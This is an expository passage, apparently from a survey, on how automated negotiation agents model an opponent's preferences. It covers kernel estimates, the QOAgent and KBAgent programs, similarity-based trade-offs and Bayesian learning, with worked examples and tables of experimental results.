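Suppose the supplier has asked for a high price and slow delivery in black, and the buyer wants a deal worth 0.7 to itself. The buyer could get that from a high price with the fastest delivery, or from a low price with delivery four-tenths of the way from slowest to fastest. With the price-first supplier's weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first deal has a similarity of 0.80 to the supplier's offer and the second 0.32. With the delivery-first supplier's weights, the similarities are 0.40 and 0.56. These are also the supplier's utilities, because its last offer was its ideal deal. A buyer with the wrong weights would therefore propose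 the deal the supplier likes less, and would gain nothing by it.

In practice there are too many deals to compare them all. The search starts from the opponent's last offer and climbs in 40 steps towards the utility the agent wants. At each step it generates 100 deals and continues from the most similar one.

Coehoorn and Jennings tested this on simulated buyers and sellers with four issues. The buyer's weights were 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.35, and the seller's were 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. They looked at one buyer proposal early in a session and one late, and averaged 50 runs of the search. Since a trade-off leaves the buyer's utility unchanged, they scored each proposal by its utility to the seller. The learned estimates came from four sets of simulated opponents, each more varied than the last.

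| What the buyer used | Seller's utility, early | Seller's utility, late |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's previous bid, for comparison | 0.206 | 0.309 |
| The seller's true weights | 0.278 | 0.830 |
| Learned weights, narrow range of tactics | 0.249 | 0.830 |
| Learned weights, wide range of tactics | 0.205 | 0.799 |
| Learned weights, deadlines also varied | 0.237 | 0.804 |
| Learned weights, reservation prices also varied | 0.201 | 0.802 |
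| Random weights | 0.217 | 0.714 |
| Random choice at each step of the search | 0.047 | 0.750 |

Early in the session, the learned weights did not do significantly better than random ones. The buyer was still demanding a lot, so few deals met its demands, and those that did differed little. Two of the four learned estimates left the seller slightly worse off than the buyer's previous bid had.

Later on, all four learned estimates beat both kinds of random choice. But a random choice at each step, which uses no information about the seller's weights, already raised the seller's utility from 0.309 to 0.750, about 85 percent of the improvement available with the true weights. This is presumably because the search starts from the seller's last offer. The learned weights added at least 60 percent of the remaining improvement.

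Adding a random error of up to 0.1 to each of the seller's true weights made no significant difference to the search's results, even though errors of that size could change the order of the weights. Coehoorn and Jennings conclude that the estimates need not be exact to be useful. They also compared the learned weights with equal weights, which Faratin had recommended for an agent with no information. The learned weights did significantly better when the seller put 0.85 of its weight on one issue, but equal weights did just as well when the seller's weights lay between 0.15 and 0.35.

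They also ran complete sessions in which both sides proposed trade-offs and conceded 0.05 of their utility whenever the talks stalled. A buyer who knew the seller's weights reached agreement after 21.2 steps on average. The buyer was not significantly slower with weights learned from the wide range of tactics, but it was significantly slower with weights learned from the most varied opponents. The product of the two utilities was highest with the true weights, lower with learned ones and lowest with random choice. The seller fully knew the buyer's preferences, so it was already finding good trade-offs whatever the buyer did.

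### Typical profiles and other people's records

A designer without enough records to estimate weights can instead use a short list of opponent types, such as the price-first and delivery-first suppliers. Lin, Kraus and colleagues took this approach with QOAgent, a program built to negotiate with people, which meets each person only once. One type might care about the long term, for instance, and another about immediate results. QOAgent updates the probability of each type after every offer it receives and every response to one of its own offers.

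To do this, QOAgent needs to know how likely each type is to make a given offer. The buyer in the first section had to make these figures up, but QOAgent computes them from the profiles. It uses what Bonardi calls Luce numbers in the seminar slides *Negociating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information*. The Luce number of an offer is its utility to a given type divided by the total utility of all possible offers to that type. In the chair example, the utilities of the twelve deals add up to 6 for each supplier. High-fast-black is worth 0.8 to the price-first supplier and 0.4 to the delivery-first one, so its Luce numbers are 0.13 and 0.07. Starting from even odds, one such bid raises the probability of price-first to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.8. The rule is cautious, and it assumes that people bid according to their own preferences, without regard to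 what the other side might accept.

QOAgent rates each possible offer twice, once for its value to QOAgent and once for how acceptable it looks to the likely opponent. It judges the offer by the lower rating, rather than simply maximising its own expected utility. This favours offers acceptable to both sides and does not require the opponent to be perfectly rational.

Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues (2006) found in their first trial, reported in *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents*, that QOAgent did significantly better than people in one of the two roles, and reached agreement more often. In the other role there was no significant difference. Lin and Kraus report that in later trials across several domains, the two sides' combined utility was also higher when QOAgent took part than when two people negotiated. They also note that QOAgent cannot construct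 a profile that is missing from its list, that it slows down when there are many offers to consider, and that nobody had shown it could negotiate well against other programs.

KBAgent, which Yinon Oshrat, Raz Lin and Sarit Kraus presented in 2009, adds a database. It too meets each person only once, so it learns from a fairly small collection of sessions between other people in the same domain. It applies Coehoorn and Jennings's density estimation to these sessions to model how people in the opponent's role behave, and not only which issues they care about.

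The trials used two domains, a job interview and talks about tobacco control. According to the 2016 overview *Human-Agent Decision-making*, KBAgent had a significant advantage in both roles, and QOAgent in only one. Oshrat and colleagues also found that KBAgent earned more than QOAgent. This is the best evidence from the period that records of other people's negotiations help in a negotiation with someone new. It does not show how much they help, because the two agents also choose offers differently. Part of any program's advantage over people must come from computing its own utilities without error.

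### When past negotiations mislead

All these methods assume that what was true in earlier sessions is still true. Coehoorn and Jennings relaxed this a little by learning separately for each service, since a firm may have different priorities when selling chairs than when selling transport. Priorities can also change within a single service. A kernel estimate can allow for this if the agent gives old records less influence. Suppose the first two records in the table of price concessions are four years old, and the buyer halves a record's influence for each year of age. This lowers the estimated weight of price from 0.51 to 0.42. It also reduces the risk of relying on outdated evidence, but the estimate now depends mostly on the record with the 12 percent change, which may be too little evidence.

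Reusing whole cases is even riskier. Masvoula and colleagues describe a system for buying used cars that finds the most similar successful negotiation in its files and adapts the counter-offers made in it. This saves planning, but it can lead to what they call the "routine trap", in which an agent keeps applying a solution after conditions have changed. The system also learns nothing from failures, so it cannot detect that sellers have recently begun to reject a certain opening offer.

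Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues point out in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2015) that an agent which never adapts becomes predictable, so an opponent with a long enough record of its behaviour can exploit it. For example, if a buyer always splits the difference in the last round, suppliers will soon learn to wait for that round.

Past opponents may also differ from the present one. If a buyer keeps separate records for each supplier, the records are relevant, but there are few of them. Pooling the records of all suppliers provides more data but mixes different kinds of supplier, so an unusual supplier will look more typical than it is. Coehoorn and Jennings's single-proposal tests reveal little about this problem, because the training opponents and the test opponent used the same family of tactics.

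One remedy is to divide the pooled records into groups. Lin and Kraus describe an agent by Katz and Kraus that played one-off games against a series of different people. These included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse. The agent learned more from each record by assuming that a person who accepted an offer would also have accepted a more generous one, and that a person who refused would also have refused a less generous one. Katz and Kraus later added separate databases for men and women, and the agent's payoffs rose. Dividing the records helps only when the groups behave differently, and it leaves fewer records in each group.

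Another remedy, which reduces the need for records, is to adapt to the individual during the talks. QOAgent does this by updating its estimate of the opponent's type. In *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures*, Gal, Kraus and colleagues built an agent for repeated negotiation that models its partner's traits. They tested it in the United States and Lebanon without earlier data on how people there would respond. The agent outperformed people in the United States. It adapted poorly in Lebanon, where it did worse than people because its partners took advantage of how reliably it kept its agreements.

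Someone selling a house for the first time has no records of earlier negotiations. Even a firm with extensive records may lack the data that Coehoorn and Jennings's kernel method requires, because it needs the weight behind each past concession, and a list of offers does not include it. Researchers who simulate opponents know the weights because they set them, and in a laboratory they can give each participant a table of scores. A purchasing department has to guess what its past suppliers cared about, and any error in those guesses carries over into its estimates for the next supplier.

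Simulation can replace missing records. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025) trains a population of artificial negotiators against one another and uses the resulting mixture as a first model of the opponent. The agent then revises the model by Bayesian learning during play. In a study where the agents bargained with people over how to divide a set of items, the combined results of agent and partner were about as good as those of pairs of people. The agents had no records of human sessions, but they had the exact rules of the game and could practise it as often as their designers liked. An agent can also learn only from the bids of the current session. This is easier for programs, which Baarslag and colleagues note may exchange thousands of bids in under a minute, than for people, who may exchange only ten.

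KBAgent needs a new set of sessions for every new domain, whereas QOAgent needs only a new list of types. Lin and Kraus report that AutONA, a program that used data from previous experiments to bargain over price and quantity, did worse than people at first and matched them only after its designers adjusted its settings. The designers expected to have to adjust them again for other environments.

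Some of what Coehoorn and Jennings's agent learns might carry over to another domain, since the changes between offers and the weights are proportions and do not depend on what the parties are trading. A small early concession on salary could mean the same as a small early concession on price. But the average weight is 0.25 in a domain with four issues and 0.1 in one with ten, so the weights would need rescaling. Job candidates also may not pace their concessions as suppliers do.

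## Predictable domains as a source of partial knowledge, 2002 to 2011

A chair buyer with no records of past suppliers still knows that the next one will want a high price. Researchers began to build this kind of knowledge into bargaining programs in the early 2000s. The knowledge is only partial, and in particular it doesn't include how much the supplier cares about each issue.

### What predictability leaves open

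An issue is predictable when a negotiator can expect some general features of the opponent's preferences, as with price but less so with colour. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2011), in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*, distinguish predictability from opposition, the extent to which the two sides want different things. A buyer and a supplier have opposed interests on price, and both know it. They both want the lorry to arrive while the warehouse is open, which is equally predictable although they agree. On colour they may agree or disagree, and neither can tell in advance. Hindriks and colleagues call an issue compatible when both sides prefer the same values. They treat the size of the domain as a separate factor, because a program has more to search and learn in a large domain. A large domain could still be predictable, for example if its millions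 of possible deals differed only in price and date.

Even if every issue is predictable, the buyer knows only how the supplier orders the values on each issue, not how much weight each issue carries. The buyer can therefore rank two deals only if one is at least as good for the supplier on every issue. The twelve chair deals make 66 pairs. A buyer who knows the supplier's order on price and delivery can rank 24 of them, and one who also knows that the supplier prefers black can rank 42. The ranking of the remaining 24 pairs depends on the weights.

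The gap matters as soon as the buyer tries to concede. Suppose the buyer has bid a middle price, fast delivery and black chairs, and now offers to take silver chairs in return for a low price. The buyer gains 0.15 on price and loses 0.2 on colour, so the concession looks small to the buyer, a net loss of 0.05. The supplier loses half the weight of price and either loses or gains the whole weight of colour. For the price-first supplier, who prefers black, the change is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, which leaves it with nothing. For a delivery-first supplier who prefers silver, the change would be −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1.

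Both suppliers want high prices and slow delivery, so the buyer cannot tell from this alone whether the offer is an unfortunate move or a real concession. Knowing that the supplier prefers black would be enough to rule out the offer, because both changes would then be worse for the supplier whatever the weights.

### Staying close to the opponent's last bid

The supplier's own bids can fill part of this gap. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) designed the Trade-Off strategy around that idea in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*. They modelled the domain instead of assigning probabilities to possible opponents, which they thought impractical when there are very many possible deals and the parties may never meet again. They assumed that a seller who has asked for £20 will prefer an offer of £18 to one of £10.

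This is the search that Coehoorn and Jennings later used: among the deals worth as much to the agent as its own previous bid, it looks for the one most like the opponent's last bid. The comparison relies on a similarity function for each issue, which is where the domain knowledge comes in. The designer chooses one or more criteria and rates every value between 0 and 1 on each. The similarity of two values on one criterion is 1 minus the difference between their ratings. Price needs only one criterion, but Faratin and colleagues use three for the colour of a car: warmth, luminosity and visibility. Yellow scores 0.9, 0.9 and 1 on these, and violet 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For a young buyer who weights the criteria at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the similarity is

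Sim(yellow, violet) = 0.7 · (1 − 0.8) + 0.2 · (1 − 0.6) + 0.1 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.27

The same calculation gives 0.76 for yellow and red. If a customer has asked for yellow, the dealer should therefore offer red before violet.

The customer's bid indicates which colour the customer likes best, and these functions only identify which other colours are near it. This improves on knowing the order of prices and delivery times. The chair supplier opened with high-slow-black, so a buyer using Trade-Off would have a reason to keep the chairs black.

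Suppose that price and delivery can take any value within a range. High-slow-black is worth 0.2 to the buyer, whose own last bid was worth 0.7, so the search, which starts from the supplier's bid, has to gain 0.5. It could do this in two steps of 0.25:

1. The buyer can gain 0.25 by moving delivery halfway to the fastest time, or by moving the price five-sixths of the way to the lowest. With the price-first supplier's weights, the first deal has a similarity of 0.90 to the supplier's bid and the second 0.50. The search continues from the first.
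2. Another 0.25 takes delivery to the fastest time, with a similarity of 0.80. Seeking the gain on price would bring the similarity down to 0.40. The buyer proposes high-fast-black, which is worth 0.8 to the supplier.

The real program compares many deals at each step, which it generates by splitting the gain at random among the issues.

A buyer who gave all three issues equal weight would have found the same deal. The buyer itself cares so much about delivery that a fairly small change there gives it the gain it needs, so the proposal stays close to what the supplier asked for. Equal weights work less well when the supplier also cares most about delivery. The next table adds equal weights to the previous section's comparison of correct and mistaken weights, and shows what each supplier gets when the buyer proposes the most similar deal worth 0.7 to itself.

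| Weights the buyer assumes | Price-first supplier's utility | Delivery-first supplier's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Those of the other supplier | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Faratin and colleagues found much the same in simulations with four issues. They gave the algorithm the opponent's exact weights, weights in the right order but of the wrong size, equal weights, or random weights. When the search was thorough, weights in the right order did as well as the exact ones. Random weights left the opponent significantly worse off than any of the other three, including equal weights. They therefore advise an agent that does not know the order of the opponent's priorities to treat all issues as equally important. These tests compared single runs, not long-run averages, but Coehoorn and Jennings later confirmed that equal weights are hard to beat unless the opponent's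 priorities are lopsided.

The results also depended on how thoroughly the algorithm searched. When it generated only five deals per step, or jumped to the target utility in a single step, the opponent gained little and often lost. A trade-off leaves the agent's own utility unchanged, but after a poor search it can still give the opponent less than the previous bid did.

Trade-offs alone do not always lead to a deal, because both sides may keep asking for too much. The "smart" version of the strategy therefore makes trade-offs until the two sides' bids stop getting closer, then lowers its own demand by 0.05. In complete sessions with equal weights, two smart agents reached the highest joint utility of any pairing, but they needed 19 of the 20 rounds allowed. When an agent that alternated between trade-offs and plain concessions met one that only conceded, they finished in 12 rounds with a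 joint utility of 1.08. Two alternating agents took 13 rounds and reached 1.18.

### Disclosing part of a profile

A negotiator can also ask the other side for some of the missing weights. *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information* (Jonker, Robu and Treur, 2007) describes a program for car sales in which each side may disclose the weights of some issues and keep the rest private. The parties negotiate the price and four accessories: air conditioning, a tow bar, extra speakers and a CD player. Each accessory comes in five levels of quality, from good to none.

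The seller's program assumes that buyers prefer better accessories to worse ones, so the buyer's order of values is predictable. The program uses this order to guess the weights the buyer has not disclosed. If the buyer gives up several levels of quality at once on an accessory, the program infers that the accessory matters little to the buyer.

In the worked example, the buyer discloses a weight of 0.176 for the tow bar. The calculation also treats the weight of price, 0.588, as known, which leaves 0.235 for the other three accessories. Between the first two bids, the buyer comes down two levels on air conditioning and three levels each on speakers and CD player. The program's conversion table gives air conditioning three shares of the remaining weight and the other two one share each, so the estimates are 0.141 for air conditioning and 0.047 for each of the others. The true weights are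 0.176 and 0.029, so the estimates are in the right order and roughly the right size.

The seller then concedes most where the buyer's weight most exceeds its own. For each accessory the program computes

δ = (buyer's weight − seller's weight) / (buyer's weight + seller's weight)

and multiplies its usual rate of concession by 1 + δ. The tow bar has a weight of only 0.029 for the seller, so δ is 0.71. The seller moves 51 percent of the way towards the buyer's request on the tow bar, instead of the usual 30. In the example this took its offer from no tow bar to a fairly good one in a single round.

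Jonker and colleagues ran the same sale with different amounts of disclosure. The buyer cared more about the tow bar and air conditioning, and the seller more about the speakers and CD player.

| Accessory weights disclosed | Guessing | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With or without | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| One | Without | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| One | With | 0.907 | 0.919 |
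| Two | Without | 0.883 | 0.872 |
| Two | With | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| Three | With or without | 0.914 | 0.902 |

Disclosing one weight and guessing each had almost no effect alone, but together they gave both sides nearly all the benefit that further disclosure could offer. When the buyer disclosed three weights, it did slightly better still, but the seller did worse.

This case was favourable because the two sides had opposite priorities among the accessories. Over 96 sessions with various profiles, disclosure and guessing improved the results by around 10 percent when the priorities differed fully and by 3 to 4 percent when they differed partly. They made no difference when the priorities were the same, since there was nothing to trade. Jonker and colleagues tuned the conversion table on their own domain and expected it to need different figures for other domains.

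The buyer could not have relied on the same assumption about the seller. In one of the test profiles, the buyer's scores for an accessory fall from 100 for good quality through 85, 70 and 30 to 0 for none. The seller's scores for the same levels are 30, 65, 80, 65 and 100. This seller would rather install nothing, but if it has to install something, it prefers the standard model to a worse or better one.

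### Six kinds of move

To compare strategies that use different amounts of knowledge, researchers need to look at each bid as well as the final deal, because a good agreement may result more from a patient opponent than from one's own bidding. In 2005 Tibor Bosse and Catholijn Jonker sorted moves into four classes according to how a new bid changes each side's utility. Hindriks and colleagues added nice and silent moves, making six classes that cover every case without overlapping.

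The examples below start from the buyer's wasteful bid in the first section, low-slow-black, which is worth 0.5 to the buyer and 0.4 to the price-first supplier.

| Move | Bidder's utility | Opponent's utility | Buyer's next bid | Buyer, supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | Rises | Rises | High-fast-black | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls or stays the same | Low-fast-black | 1.0, 0.2 |
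| Concession | Falls | Rises or stays the same | Middle-slow-black | 0.35, 0.7 |
| Unfortunate | Falls or stays the same | Falls | Low-slow-silver | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Nice | Stays the same | Rises | High-fast-silver | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Silent | Stays the same | Stays the same | Low-slow-black again | 0.5, 0.4 |

The buyer sees only the change in its own utility. When its utility falls, the buyer has made either a concession or an unfortunate move, and it needs to know something about the supplier to tell which. The Trade-Off strategy is designed to make nice moves, but if its similarity functions are wrong, some of its moves will be unfortunate.

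Five of the six kinds of move can be useful in negotiation. For example, a selfish move may signal displeasure at the opponent's last bid, and a fortunate move can repair an earlier mistake. The sixth kind, the unfortunate move, has no use, but Bosse and Jonker observed both people and a bargaining program making unfortunate moves, though people made fewer.

### Four strategies in three domains

Hindriks and colleagues used these classes to compare four strategies:

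- Random Walker bids at random, except that it never proposes a deal worth less than 0.6 to itself. It serves as a baseline.
- ABMP, which Jonker and Treur published in 2001, is the forerunner of the car-sale program that uses disclosed weights. It has no model of the domain or the opponent. At each turn it lowers its demand by a tenth of the gap between what its own last bid and the opponent's are worth to it, and it spreads the concession over all the issues.
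- Trade-Off, in its smart version, uses similarity functions.
- A Bayesian learner estimates the opponent's preferences from the bids of the current session.

Each strategy played against itself and every other strategy, in both roles, in three domains. The first was the sale of a second-hand car, with five issues. The second was a service contract with four issues, all predictable, on which the parties had strongly opposed interests. The third was AMPO vs City, a negotiation between a police union and a city, where eight of the ten issues were predictable but the strategies had no information about the opponent's weights.

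In the car sale, price was predictable, and so were one side's other preferences. Hindriks and colleagues name the buyer as the predictable side in one passage and the seller in another. The profiles that Jonker and colleagues used for car sales suggest it was the buyer.

To measure how well a strategy takes account of what the opponent wants, Hindriks and colleagues compare each bid b with b*, the deal that is best for the opponent among all those worth the same to the bidder:

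PrefSens = (1/n) · Σ [U_opponent(b*) − U_opponent(b)]

The sum runs over the strategy's n bids. They call this sensitivity to the opponent's preferences, although a perfectly sensitive strategy scores 0 and higher scores are worse. The buyer's bid of low-slow-black gives the supplier 0.4. High-fast-silver is worth the same to the buyer and gives the supplier 0.6, so the bid falls short by 0.2. The measure is crude in such a small domain, because high-fast-silver would get a perfect score even though both sides prefer the same deal in black.

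The next table gives the average shortfall for each strategy. The two figures in each cell are for the two roles.

| Strategy | Car sale | Service contract | Police union and city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Trade-Off | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.22 |
| ABMP | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.42, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Random Walker | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.57 |

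Trade-Off did better than ABMP in every domain. Its margin was by far the largest in the service contract, where its similarity functions matched the order of the opponent's preferences exactly. Its shortfall was slightly smaller there than in the car sale, although the service contract has many more possible deals. This fits the idea that predictability helps, but three domains are too few to prove it. The domains also differ in size and opposition as well as predictability, and the police negotiation, where Trade-Off did worst, was the largest.

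The Bayesian learner had the smallest shortfall in every domain, even the fully predictable one. It had no domain-specific knowledge, though it made general assumptions about the form of preferences. The bids apparently provided information about the opponent's priorities that the similarity functions could not.

Trade-Off's results depended heavily on its opponent. In the police negotiation its shortfall was at most 0.04 against itself and the Bayesian learner, but between 0.35 and 0.46 against ABMP and Random Walker. Its unfortunate moves show the same pattern:

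| Trade-Off's opponent, police negotiation | Unfortunate moves in each role |
|---|---|
| Random Walker | 36%, 37% |
| ABMP | 27%, 32% |
| Trade-Off | 10%, 9% |
| Bayesian learner | 2%, 6% |

Trade-Off uses the opponent's last bid as a guide to what the opponent wants. This doesn't work if the opponent bids randomly, and it works poorly against ABMP, which concedes on every issue without regard to the other side's priorities. ABMP's bids therefore move away from the Pareto frontier, and so do those of a strategy that stays close to them.

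Trade-Off's average share of unfortunate moves was 17 to 18 percent in the car sale, 16 to 22 percent in the service contract and 19 to 21 percent in the police negotiation. These averages do not show that Trade-Off makes more unfortunate moves when it has less domain knowledge, as Hindriks and colleagues conclude. The share depended much more on the opponent than on the domain.

Only 1 or 2 percent of ABMP's moves in the police negotiation were unfortunate, even though it knew nothing about the other side. Hindriks and colleagues report that their version of the case had no compatible issues, although in the original both parties wanted the police commissioner fired. If the parties want opposite things on every issue, whatever one gives up must help the other. ABMP still had a shortfall of 0.42, because it gave up as much on issues the opponent hardly cared about as on the important ones.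 In the car sale, where the seller's preferences are presumably not the simple reverse of the buyer's, its share of unfortunate moves rose to 12 percent in one role and 21 percent in the other.

These differences in bidding had surprisingly little effect on what the strategies earned in the car sale:

| Strategy | Average utility, seller or buyer role A | Average utility, role B |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
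| Trade-Off | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian learner | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Random Walker | 0.75 | 0.78 |

ABMP, developed for this domain, earned at least as much as Trade-Off in both roles. In each of the other two domains, the Bayesian learner had the highest average utility in both roles, while Trade-Off and ABMP tied in one role and Trade-Off led ABMP by 0.03 in the other. Sensitivity measures how much a bid offers the opponent for a given loss of utility to the bidder. An agent benefits from it only if making the opponent a better offer brings agreement sooner or on better terms, which also depends on how fast the agent concedes and how the opponent responds.

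### Why a wrong domain model can be worse than none

A plausible assumption about the car seller's preferences can lead the buyer to make a bid that is worse for both sides. Suppose the seller has asked to install no speakers, and the buyer has proposed the standard ones. A buyer who assumes that sellers always prefer cheaper accessories will offer to accept meagre speakers, which are closer to none. The buyer's score for the speakers then falls from 70 to 30, and the seller's from 80 to 65. A buyer who assumed nothing about sellers could have repeated the last bid and kept both scores higher.

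Mistaken weights do similar damage, as the table of assumed weights shows. The search finds the best deal according to its measure, so if the measure ranks the supplier's priorities backwards, a more thorough search only finds a deal that fits those wrong priorities better. Equal weights favour no issue, so the buyer's own priorities determine the trade-off, which works well when the supplier's priorities differ from the buyer's.

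A domain model that is right about suppliers in general can also be wrong about a particular one. Most suppliers prefer slow delivery, but one short of warehouse space may want to deliver the chairs quickly. If the buyer offers this supplier slow delivery as a concession, the buyer loses 0.5 and the supplier loses its weight for delivery, which is 0.2 if it puts price first.

The buyer may not notice the mistake. Tykhonov points out that a strategy cannot detect from a domain model alone that its concession has made things worse for the opponent. When the supplier refuses, a buyer who trusts the model may conclude that the concession was too small and make an offer that is even worse for the supplier. The similarity functions in Trade-Off are fixed before the session, so refusals do not change them.

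Hindriks and colleagues recommend combining knowledge of the domain with knowledge of the opponent. Faratin and colleagues had already suggested one way to do this, in which an agent uses similarity functions to set its first guesses about the opponent's choices and revises them with Bayes' rule as the bids come in.

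## Learning preferences from the bids of a single negotiation, 2008 to 2017

The Bayesian learner that did so well in the previous section's comparison had only the bids of the current session to learn from. Tykhonov argues that a program has no other source in a closed negotiation, where the parties exchange only bids. Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, estimate that parties usually make between 5 and 30 moves before an agreement, and a program can learn little from a single bid. In 2008 they made the problem manageable with two assumptions about the opponent, concerning the form of its profile and how it concedes.

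### A list of possible profiles

The algorithm starts with a list of complete profiles the opponent might have. Each profile combines a ranking of the issues with a shape for the scores on each issue.

The ranking determines the weights. With n issues, the least important gets rank 1 and the most important rank n, and the weight of issue i is

wᵢ = 2 · rᵢ / (n · (n + 1))

With three issues the weights are always 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, in some order. The list does not include the price-first supplier's true weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because it does not allow ties. It also excludes lopsided priorities, since with four issues the top weight is always 0.4. Hindriks and Tykhonov accept these limits because Faratin and colleagues had found that the order of the weights is usually enough for a good trade-off.

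The algorithm considers three shapes for the scores. Downhill and uphill scores follow a straight line, falling as the value rises, as a buyer's do for price, or rising with it, as a seller's do. Triangular scores peak at a value in between and fall on both sides, which might suit the quantity of goods ordered. The chair domain has 6 possible rankings, 3 shapes for price (the triangle peaks at the middle price), 2 for delivery and 2 for colour, so the list contains 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 profiles. A buyer who already knows how the supplier orders the values for price and delivery needs only 12 of them.

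The true scores need not match any single shape, because the algorithm averages over the list. Suppose the buyer gives uphill price scores a probability of 0.8 and a peak at the middle price a probability of 0.2. The estimated score is then 0.8 for the high price and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the middle one. But no average of these shapes can dip in the middle, so the algorithm cannot reproduce the profile of the car seller in the previous section, who liked meagre speakers less than either standard ones or none. Colours can cause the same problem, since they have no natural order and a supplier's two favourites may be at opposite ends of the order the designer picks.

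### Turning a bid into a probability

To apply Bayes' rule, the buyer needs the chance that a supplier with a given profile would make a given bid. In the first section the buyer guessed these chances, and QOAgent computed them from the profiles alone. Hindriks and Tykhonov bring in time. They assume that the opponent opens with its favourite deal and then concedes steadily, so that the utility of its bids to itself should be about

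u′(t) = 1 − 0.05 · t

where t is 0 for the first bid, 1 for the second and so on. They grant that real opponents may not behave this way, but somebody usually has to concede if there is to be an agreement. They also do not require the opponent to keep exactly to this line. A profile H gets credit according to how near its own valuation of the bid comes to the expected utility:

P(bid | H) = (1 / (σ · √(2π))) · exp(−(U_H(bid) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

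This is the normal curve, centred on the expected utility. The spread σ expresses how unsure the buyer is about the opponent's pace.

The supplier's opening bid, high-slow-black, should be worth 1.0 to the supplier. It is worth that to both a price-first and a delivery-first supplier, so the buyer can't infer the weights from it. But the bid is evidence about the order of values, because a price-first supplier who preferred silver would value it at only 0.8. With a spread of 0.2, the probability that a price-first supplier prefers black rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If the buyer had been equally unsure whether this supplier wanted high or low prices, the same bid would have raised the probability of high prices to 0.99, because price has a much larger weight.

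The supplier's second bid is high-fast-black, and the expected utility is now 0.95. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the buyer considers only two profiles, with the exact weights from the first section, and still thinks they are equally likely.

| | Hypothesis A, price-first | Hypothesis B, delivery-first |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of price, delivery, colour | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Utility of high-fast-black | 0.8 | 0.4 |
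| Distance from 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| exp(−distance² / 0.08) | 0.755 | 0.023 |
| Probability after the bid | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The factor in front of the exponential is the same for both hypotheses and cancels, so the probability of A is 0.755 / (0.755 + 0.023) = 0.97. The buyer can estimate what any deal is worth to this supplier by averaging over the hypotheses. The estimate is 0.79 for high-fast-black and 0.41 for low-slow-black.

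Much of this confidence comes from the choice of the spread, σ. The same bid would have raised the probability of A to only 0.64 with σ at 0.5, and to more than 0.999 with σ at 0.1. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that a buyer that is too certain about the opponent's pace may quickly learn the wrong profile.

The two-profile example also makes the method look more effective than it is. If the buyer knows the supplier's order of values within each issue but considers all six rankings of the issues, one bid of high-fast-black leaves a probability of 0.65 that delivery matters least to the supplier, 0.28 that it comes second and 0.06 that it matters most. The bid does not help the buyer decide whether price matters more than colour, because the supplier has not yet conceded on either.

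### Learning each issue separately

With n issues and m shapes per issue, the list contains n! · mⁿ profiles. For ten issues with five shapes each, that is about 35 trillion, and the algorithm has to update all of them after every bid. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore designed a second version that keeps two sets of probabilities for each issue, one for its weight and one for the shape of its scores. If each weight can take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the ten issues need only 10 × (11 + 5) = 160 probabilities.

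To judge a hypothesis about one issue, the algorithm fills in everything else with its current best estimates. For a possible weight w of issue k, it computes

U(bid) = Σ (estimated weight · estimated score, over all other issues) + w · (estimated score on issue k)

and compares the result with u′(t) as before. It has to use the estimates from before the bid for all the issues. Otherwise the issues it updates last would depend on the ones it had just changed.

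Suppose the buyer knows the supplier's order of values and estimates each weight at a third. On high-fast-black, the supplier scores 1 for price, 0 for delivery and 1 for colour. Delivery and colour together contribute 0.33, so a price weight of 0.6 implies a utility of 0.93, close to the expected 0.95, while a weight of 0.2 implies 0.53. The bid therefore supports the higher price weight almost nine times as strongly, and the same holds for colour. Delivery adds nothing to the bid's utility whatever its weight, so the probabilities of its possible weights don't change. In the full version, the weights must add up to 1, so the bid directly implies that delivery matters less. The separate version makes delivery less important only by raising the other two weights.

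Hindriks and Tykhonov expected this version to gain more than the first from partial domain knowledge. If the buyer knows for certain that suppliers prefer high prices, every estimate that relies on the price scores is based on a fact instead of another estimate. They also planned to start the algorithm from an average of many negotiators' profiles in the same domain, which would make a domain model the prior for an opponent model.

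### Experiments with and without domain knowledge

The 2008 experiments used the "smart" strategy that Faratin and colleagues had designed, but replaced its similarity functions with the learned profile. One version of the learning agent had domain knowledge from the start and another had none. Hindriks and Tykhonov compared both with Trade-Off, which uses domain knowledge, and ABMP, which does not. The opponent always used Trade-Off.

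In a job negotiation with five issues, the employer and employee wanted the same thing on one issue. The learning agent with domain knowledge made bids that almost coincided with the Pareto frontier. The learning agent without domain knowledge took a little time to learn the scores before its weights improved. Both learning agents reached agreements close to the frontier, but Trade-Off and ABMP did not. Trade-Off made several unfortunate moves because it assumed equal weights when the two sides cared about different issues.

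The second test used the service contract from the previous section, whose four issues have 30 values each, which makes 810,000 possible deals. Here the dealer's strategy varied while the buyer kept to Trade-Off:

| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-Off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
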